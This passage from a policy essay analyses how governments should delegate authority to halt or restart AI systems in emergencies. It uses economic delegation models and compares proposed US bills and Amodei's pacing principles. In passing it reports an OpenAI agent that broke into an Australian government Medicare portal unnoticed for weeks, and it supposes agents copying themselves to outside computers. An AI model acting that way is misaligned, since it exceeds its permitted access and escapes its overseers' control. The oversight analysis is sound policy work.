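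The skeptic's best point is that AI itself has provided only a few cases, and most of them became public because a company chose to disclose them, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach. Any link between past records and later conduct could therefore reflect which companies disclose the most. The few comparisons available don't support the scorecards either. The AI Safety Index graded Anthropic above OpenAI on evidence gathered just before the June shutdown, but that month OpenAI accepted a government request to limit a model, while Anthropic resisted a request to withdraw one. This is the best comparison available, but it is a poor test because OpenAI had less to undo.

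### What takes longer than a few hours

The case that the record predicts conduct is strongest for things that nobody can produce during a crisis. If they are missing just before an emergency, they will almost certainly be missing when it begins. TEPCO could not train its staff on a neglected cooling system after the plant lost power. American officials needed weeks to estimate the flow from BP's well realistically because they had no good way of measuring it when the leak began. Australian officials could not give OpenAI a better address after its warning had gone to a public inbox.

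Having emergency arrangements in place offers only limited reassurance. Japan had an agreed communication route and an emergency center, and both failed. The pandemic scores gave countries credit for capacities that their leaders then used badly. A channel that people have used recently, preferably at night and under pressure, is much better evidence of readiness than one that exists only in a plan.

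It is harder to judge whether a developer's past candor predicts its candor in a crisis. TEPCO was secretive both before and after the Fukushima accident, and Boeing concealed information from a regulator that trusted it. A company that hides small failures probably won't be open about a large one, when it has more to lose. But the evidence is a handful of disasters, and nobody has counted the secretive companies that told the truth in a crisis. This evidence is enough to justify suspicion of a developer with a history of concealment. A developer with no known history of concealment may just have hidden things better, so its record doesn't justify much confidence.

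The skeptic is therefore mostly right about general character and mostly wrong about specific, practiced abilities. The six indicators contain some of each.

| Indicator | Support as a predictor | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Some, if testers learn to check the company's claims for themselves | Officials misjudged BP's leak; the FAA lacked information about MCAS |
| Commitments | None for signing; untested for precise promises kept at a cost | Responsible Care members cut pollution no faster than other companies |
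| Lobbying | Very little, except as a sign of which safeguards will be missing | TEPCO resisted rules on severe accidents and was unprepared for one |
| Control of the company | A little, for predicting confusion over who decides | TEPCO's headquarters and plant manager acted on opposite decisions |
| Incident reporting | Some, for how quickly and candidly a company will report | TEPCO's secrecy carried over into the crisis |
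| Government conduct | Some, for whether officials pass on and use what they hear | NISA's silence at Fukushima; the suppressed estimates of BP's leak |

"Some" support here means that several cases suggest the same conclusion and there is a plausible reason for it. It doesn't mean that anyone has measured the effect. There is no support for using an overall readiness score, or a friendly relationship between a company and its regulator, to predict conduct in a crisis.

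Drills could supply some of the missing data fairly cheaply. Officials could time each developer's reports and answers during drills, then compare those times with its performance in real incidents. If the developers that were slow in drills were also slow in real incidents, officials would have the first direct evidence that a measure of AI readiness predicts performance. The drills should be unannounced, because people behave better when they know they are being tested.

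## Deciding how much authority to delegate

Officials can't wait for years of drill results, so they have to use the thin record that exists to decide what to leave to the developers. In the late 1970s, Bengt Holmström set out a simple economic model for this kind of choice. It compares the harm from leaving a decision to somebody who is well informed but wants something slightly different with the harm from making it yourself while knowing less.

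### The cost of guessing and the cost of bias

Suppose an AI system has begun to behave dangerously, and somebody has to choose how much of it to leave running, from 0 (everything off) to 1 (normal operation). The right level depends on how serious the problem is. The company knows the right level, but the government considers every level between 0 and 1 equally likely. The government's loss is the square of the gap between the level chosen and the right one, so one large mistake is worse than several small ones that add up to the same size.

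A government that doesn't know how much of the system should stay on does best to leave half of it running, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. The company could choose better, but it also wants to keep its customers, so it leaves too much running by some amount b, its bias. The loss from letting the company decide is b², so delegation is better if b² is less than 1/12, which means a bias below about 0.29. A company with a bias of 0.2 would leave half the system on when it should have left 30% on. The government would lose 0.04 by letting that company decide, less than half of what it would lose on average by deciding itself.

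Officials could instead keep the decision and ask the company for advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that, in this example, whenever the bias is small enough for the advice to be useful, officials would do better by delegating. Officials who know about the bias discount the advice, and the company expects them to, so most of its knowledge never reaches them. With a bias of 0.2, the company can credibly tell officials only whether the right level is below 0.1, and acting on that advice leaves a loss of about 0.061. The one message that gets through is that nearly everything should be off, because a company that wants to keep its system running would hardly say so if it weren't true.

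### How the trust record enters

Nobody outside a company knows its b. Officials can at most estimate it from the company's record, with a mean m and a standard deviation s, which measures their uncertainty. The expected loss from delegating is then m² + s², so uncertainty about a company raises the expected loss just as known selfishness does.

Suppose the government's estimate of a company's bias has mean m = 0.20 and standard deviation s = 0.25. The expected loss from delegating is 0.04 + 0.0625 = 0.1025. The government should keep control, because its loss would then be only 0.083, even though it would have delegated to a company it knew had a bias of exactly 0.20. The difference of about 0.019 between the two losses is a small example of a trust deficit.

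Now suppose that a central decision is slow and the delay adds 0.03 to the loss. The government's total loss rises to about 0.113, which makes delegation the better choice. Officials would then be delegating to a company they don't much trust because deciding centrally would be worse.

Officials could also try to learn more about the company. If checks on its conduct confirm that its bias is around 0.20 and cut s to 0.10, the loss from delegating falls to 0.05. The checks might instead reveal a much larger bias, in which case officials should keep control. Checking may also change the company's behavior, since it is less likely to do something outrageous while an outsider is reading its logs.

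Anthropic and OpenAI both reserved the right to relax their safety rules if a rival went ahead, which suggests a larger m. The British government's refusal to say which models it has tested leaves s large, because outsiders lack evidence that could have been favorable or unfavorable.

### Capping the company's choice

A government can delegate part of its authority. *Optimal Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) works out when it is best to let the informed party choose freely within limits. In this example, the best limit is a cap that lets the company choose any level up to 1 − b.

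With a bias of 0.2, the cap is 0.8. A company that wants to go higher must believe that the right level is above 0.6. The right level is then between 0.6 and 1, and 0.8 is the best guess. In general, the cap binds in a fraction 2b of cases, where it reduces the average loss from b² to b²/3. The average loss over all cases is b² − (4/3)b³, or about 0.029 for a bias of 0.2.

The cap helps most with companies that officials would otherwise refuse to trust. At a bias of 0.3, free delegation loses 0.09, slightly more than guessing, but capped delegation loses only 0.054. Capped delegation beats guessing until the bias reaches 0.5. The cap is then 1/2 and the company always chooses it, which is the same choice the government would make on its own.

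Under the cap, the company can shut down as much as it likes without asking anyone, and it needs permission only to leave nearly everything running. Officials can set different caps for different developers, and a higher cap would be a sensible reward for a company that lets outsiders check its conduct.

### What the numbers leave out

All of these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured a developer's bias, and there is no way to convert a C+ on the AI Safety Index into a value of m. The 0.03 for delay is invented too, and the true figure could be many times larger if an agent were copying itself to outside computers. The formula for the cap also assumes that officials know the bias exactly.

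The model also omits a lot. It treats shutting down too much and shutting down too little as equally bad, although some damage is permanent. It assumes the company knows the right answer, but OpenAI may have taken 54 days to notice that its agent had been inside an Australian government portal. It assumes the government wants the right outcome, which Anthropic would dispute. And it covers only one decision by one company, so it ignores pressure from rivals and what a company learns from how officials treated it last time.

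Despite these objections, as a rough guide, delegation becomes more attractive when delay would do more harm and when officials are more confident in the company. It becomes less attractive as officials learn enough about the incident to decide for themselves.

### Why stopping needs less trust than resuming

For the company with m = 0.20 and s = 0.25, a loss of 0.03 from waiting for officials is enough to justify letting the company decide while its agent is loose. Once the system is off, the danger no longer grows while officials deliberate, so that loss disappears. The government should then decide whether to restart the system, even though its opinion of the company hasn't changed.

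Officials will also know more by then. If they can rule out half of the possible range after a few days with the logs, the loss from their best guess falls to a quarter of what it was, about 0.021. Delegating to a company would then produce a smaller loss only if the company's known bias were below about 0.14.

Officials also have less reason to question a company's motives when it wants to halt its own product than when it wants to continue. Halting means giving up revenue, so officials have little reason to suspect the company of selfishness. If it wants to continue, it may have sound technical reasons, but it would say the same thing if it were only thinking of its customers. A mistaken halt is also easier to repair than a mistaken decision to continue. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the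 danger, and no later decision could make up for that.

Stopping a model can cause harm. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models froze customers' automated work halfway through, and the Pentagon's whole complaint about Anthropic was that a supplier might withdraw its software during an operation. A company could also claim a safety halt to put pressure on a customer. Officials can address most of these problems by agreeing in advance on a fallback for hospitals, power companies and the armed forces, and by requiring the company to explain itself soon after it halts. Explaining afterwards does not delay the halt, and mission command lets a subordinate who cannot reach his commander act first for the same reason.

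The authority to continue is the hardest to supervise because continuing requires no action. A developer that decides a strange log entry is too minor to report has used that authority, and officials may never learn that there was a decision to make.

| Decision | What the company could decide alone | What it could not | Trust required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a training run | When to halt, and how much | Whether to tell officials about a serious incident | Little |
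| Withdraw a model in use | When to withdraw it, with an agreed fallback for critical users | Whether to leave it up after an agreed trigger | Little, or moderate where vital services depend on it |
| Warn those affected | Whom to warn first, and how | Whether to stay silent | Little |
| Share technical evidence | What to send first | Whether to withhold logs that officials ask for | Moderate, since only the company knows what exists |
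| Resume | Minor cases, under rules agreed beforehand | When to restart after a serious incident | A great deal |

A company needs no permission to stop, so a government can help by promising not to penalize a good-faith halt that turns out to have been unnecessary. Officials would need a contract or a statute to control restarting after a voluntary halt.

### Substitutes for trust

Most proposals for AI emergencies can be read as ways to reduce the need for trust. Some give officials more information, some shorten the delay, and a few limit what the company can do.

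Agreeing on a trigger in advance removes a judgment that a company's bias could distort. If both sides have agreed in writing that a developer halts and reports whenever an agent reaches a computer outside its test environment, nobody at the company has to decide at the time whether the incident is serious. Somani and colleagues recommend well-defined escalation protocols inside companies and shared criteria for detecting a loss of control. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, the Chatham House study of earlier crises, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) want governments to define the conditions for their own crisis powers too, "subject to democratic accountability". But triggers work badly for incidents that nobody imagined, and a company that applies its own trigger can always decide that an incident falls just short of it.

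Several laws now impose notification deadlines, which keep the government better informed but give it no power over the company. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, predicted that voluntary information-sharing would probably be insufficient as transparency became more burdensome for companies. It recommended that officials plan for mandatory sharing and testing in case the voluntary system failed. The Medicare breach seems to support the prediction, since OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 days before telling Australia.

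Independent evaluators working inside a company could speed up both detection and reporting. If they read the same monitoring output as the staff, they may notice an incident the staff missed, and they will know when the staff noticed one. This is the most direct way to reduce s, but it depends on evaluators being free to call officials quickly and without asking the company first. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's October draft bill would give independent evaluators 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. That is reasonable for a finding in a long study, but an evaluator who sees an agent escaping should call officials immediately.

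The phone number is the easiest item to arrange. OpenAI's warning to Australia sat unread in an inbox for almost 36 hours, and a named contact who could be reached at night would have avoided nearly all of that delay. Wilkinson and colleagues propose diplomatic back-channels and networks of experts, modelled on the Cold War's "red phones". Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. American developers need a line to their own government at least as much. Contacts go out of date, though, and may do so quickly at CAISI, which lost two directors in 2026.

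CNAS recommends regular tabletop exercises with officials, companies and nonprofits, along with a standing procedure for reviewing incidents. Somani and colleagues want developers to rehearse their escalation protocols. Exercises shorten delays because people learn whom to call. They also give officials evidence about a company's conduct that the company didn't choose to publish. However, a tabletop exercise is mostly conversation, so finding out whether the engineers can switch the system off requires having someone try it.

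All of these measures rely on some cooperation. A statutory power to halt a system is the only one that works on a company that refuses. Like the cap, it leaves the company free to be more cautious than officials require. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the July kill-switch bill would require companies to build a way to shut a model down and would let Homeland Security order the shutdown. Both provisions are necessary, and the power is of little use without prompt reporting, because officials can't order a halt to something they haven't heard about.

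### Amodei's five principles

On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed that Congress write several of these substitutes into law. He considers a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but thinks it has to slow down. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, lists what the law would contain:

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they start to train it or use it internally, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
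- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- Evaluators would have employee-like access inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- Models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety could not be trained further or deployed.

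*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the wait at 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can follow. It would also help in an emergency, because officials and evaluators would have time to learn how a model behaves before it shapes its successor.

The power to block internal training matters most for readiness. OpenAI never intended to release the model that broke into the Medicare portal, so a rule covering only releases would not have applied to it. Amodei's position seems to have changed since October. Anthropic's draft bill would have required every block to go through a federal court and restricted what states could do. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as now writing that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling". It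 is unclear whether he would still require every order to go through a court first.

Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for Congress. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. And for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making AI more capable.

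BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out that 14 days is much shorter than the wait Amodei recommends for everyone. Amodei says the company may lengthen it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the offer is almost worthless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI starts to improve itself, so the waits would add only 12 weeks. This is a fair criticism of the 14 days as a way to slow development, but a weaker one of them as a trial run, since a company that has never made its researchers wait can't know what it would lose by waiting.

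These steps are still weak evidence of trustworthiness. The 14-day promise is more precise than most, but Anthropic describes its measures as experiments and is the only source for whether it carries them out. It had also listed its shares on the stock market less than two weeks earlier. Parekh notes that they rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors apparently didn't see much of a sacrifice. An evaluator inside the company could confirm from its computing records whether it kept the 14-day promise.

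### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

Hashim and colleagues compare the three serious bills that were before Congress in early December, none of which had passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer |
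| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with power to block |
| Substitute for trust it relies on most | Outside checks | A license | Inside checks and emergency halt orders |

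The SAFE AI Act would help most with an emergency. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. Testing at that stage might have caught an agent like the one in Australia, while later testing would not have. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give companies their own reason to prevent breaches. The government could stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and companies would face civil penalties for violations (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary would gain the power to issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

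For a year and a half, the secretary would have the power to halt a model but no evaluators inside the companies to advise him on whether to use it. The government was in roughly this position when it acted against Anthropic in June 2026. Even without that expertise, a halt power is better than an export rule that forces a company to cut off access worldwide, because officials could apply it to a single system.

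The MONITOR Act's license would give officials a strong position just before a release. It would help less with a system that escapes during training or turns dangerous after approval, although the Act's blocking power might help in those cases. The FRONTIER Act would require the least of companies. Its July version had six sponsors, three from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, which praised that version, reported that it would take precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Trahan's revision dropped that provision, and Obernolte, the leading Republican, has not formally joined it. The SAFE AI Act, backed by Maloy, is therefore the only one of the three bills with Republican support.

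Whichever bill passes, its effect would depend on the agency that runs it. Commenting on an earlier blueprint for a check before release, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that such a check constrains developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. CAISI's capacity was small in late 2026. The institute also questioned whether the country needs a new industry of private assessors for only about five frontier developers. Government testers, it noted, might be faster and more independent. This argument favors the SAFE AI Act's approach, provided that Congress funds it. Testers who could earn several times as much at the companies they test will be hard to keep.

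### Overreach and capture

People who fear state overreach can point to a recent example. An administration that banned Anthropic from federal work over a contract term might also use an emergency power to settle a quarrel. In the delegation model, suppose officials are guessing and also want to punish the company, so they leave 0.15 too little running. The public's average loss is then 1/12 + 0.15², or about 0.106, slightly worse than the 0.1025 from leaving the decision to the company with the uncertain bias. A government's misconduct can therefore remove the reason for giving it control, even if the company's record is poor.

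The better response is to limit the power. A halt order could apply only to the system that caused the alarm and expire after a few days unless a judge extended it, and officials could be required to give the company their evidence in writing. The company would obey first and argue afterwards. Anthropic's October draft puts the argument before the halt, which loses the advantage of stopping early. These limits would have forced officials in June to show Anthropic what Amazon had found. They would also make it easier for a company to comply with an order it thinks is wrong, because it would know when the order ended.

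The opposite fear is regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks argues audits and evaluators are fixed costs that "big labs can absorb" but that would crush small firms with many customized models. Amodei's proposal covers only companies at or near the frontier, so this objection mostly doesn't apply to it. The objection would be stronger if lawmakers extended the rules to smaller models, which some safety advocates want because anyone can download and alter many of them.

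In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the head of the company that is winning the race should set its pace. A coalition of advocacy groups similarly demanded binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits in a letter to the Senate that ARI (2026) published in September. They are right that the government should have the final say. But officials will need the developers' knowledge to write good standards, so the practical safeguard is to keep companies from choosing or paying their own examiners. Boeing's regulator shows what can happen without that safeguard. Officials could also move evaluators between companies every year or so, before they grow too friendly with the people they oversee.

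### Agreements that don't need a new law

Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act immediately, most of it would not take effect before mid-2028. Until then, officials must rely mainly on voluntary arrangements. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Officials could ask for contracts that let these auditors go directly to CAISI without the company's consent.

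They could also ask each developer to sign a short agreement about restarting systems. After a serious incident, the company would keep the affected system off until its auditor and CAISI had both confirmed that the problem was contained. The auditor and CAISI would have a fixed time to answer, perhaps ten days, so the company would not have to fear an open-ended pause, which Amodei may have wanted to avoid in June. If the time ran out, officials who still wanted the system off would have to persuade a judge.
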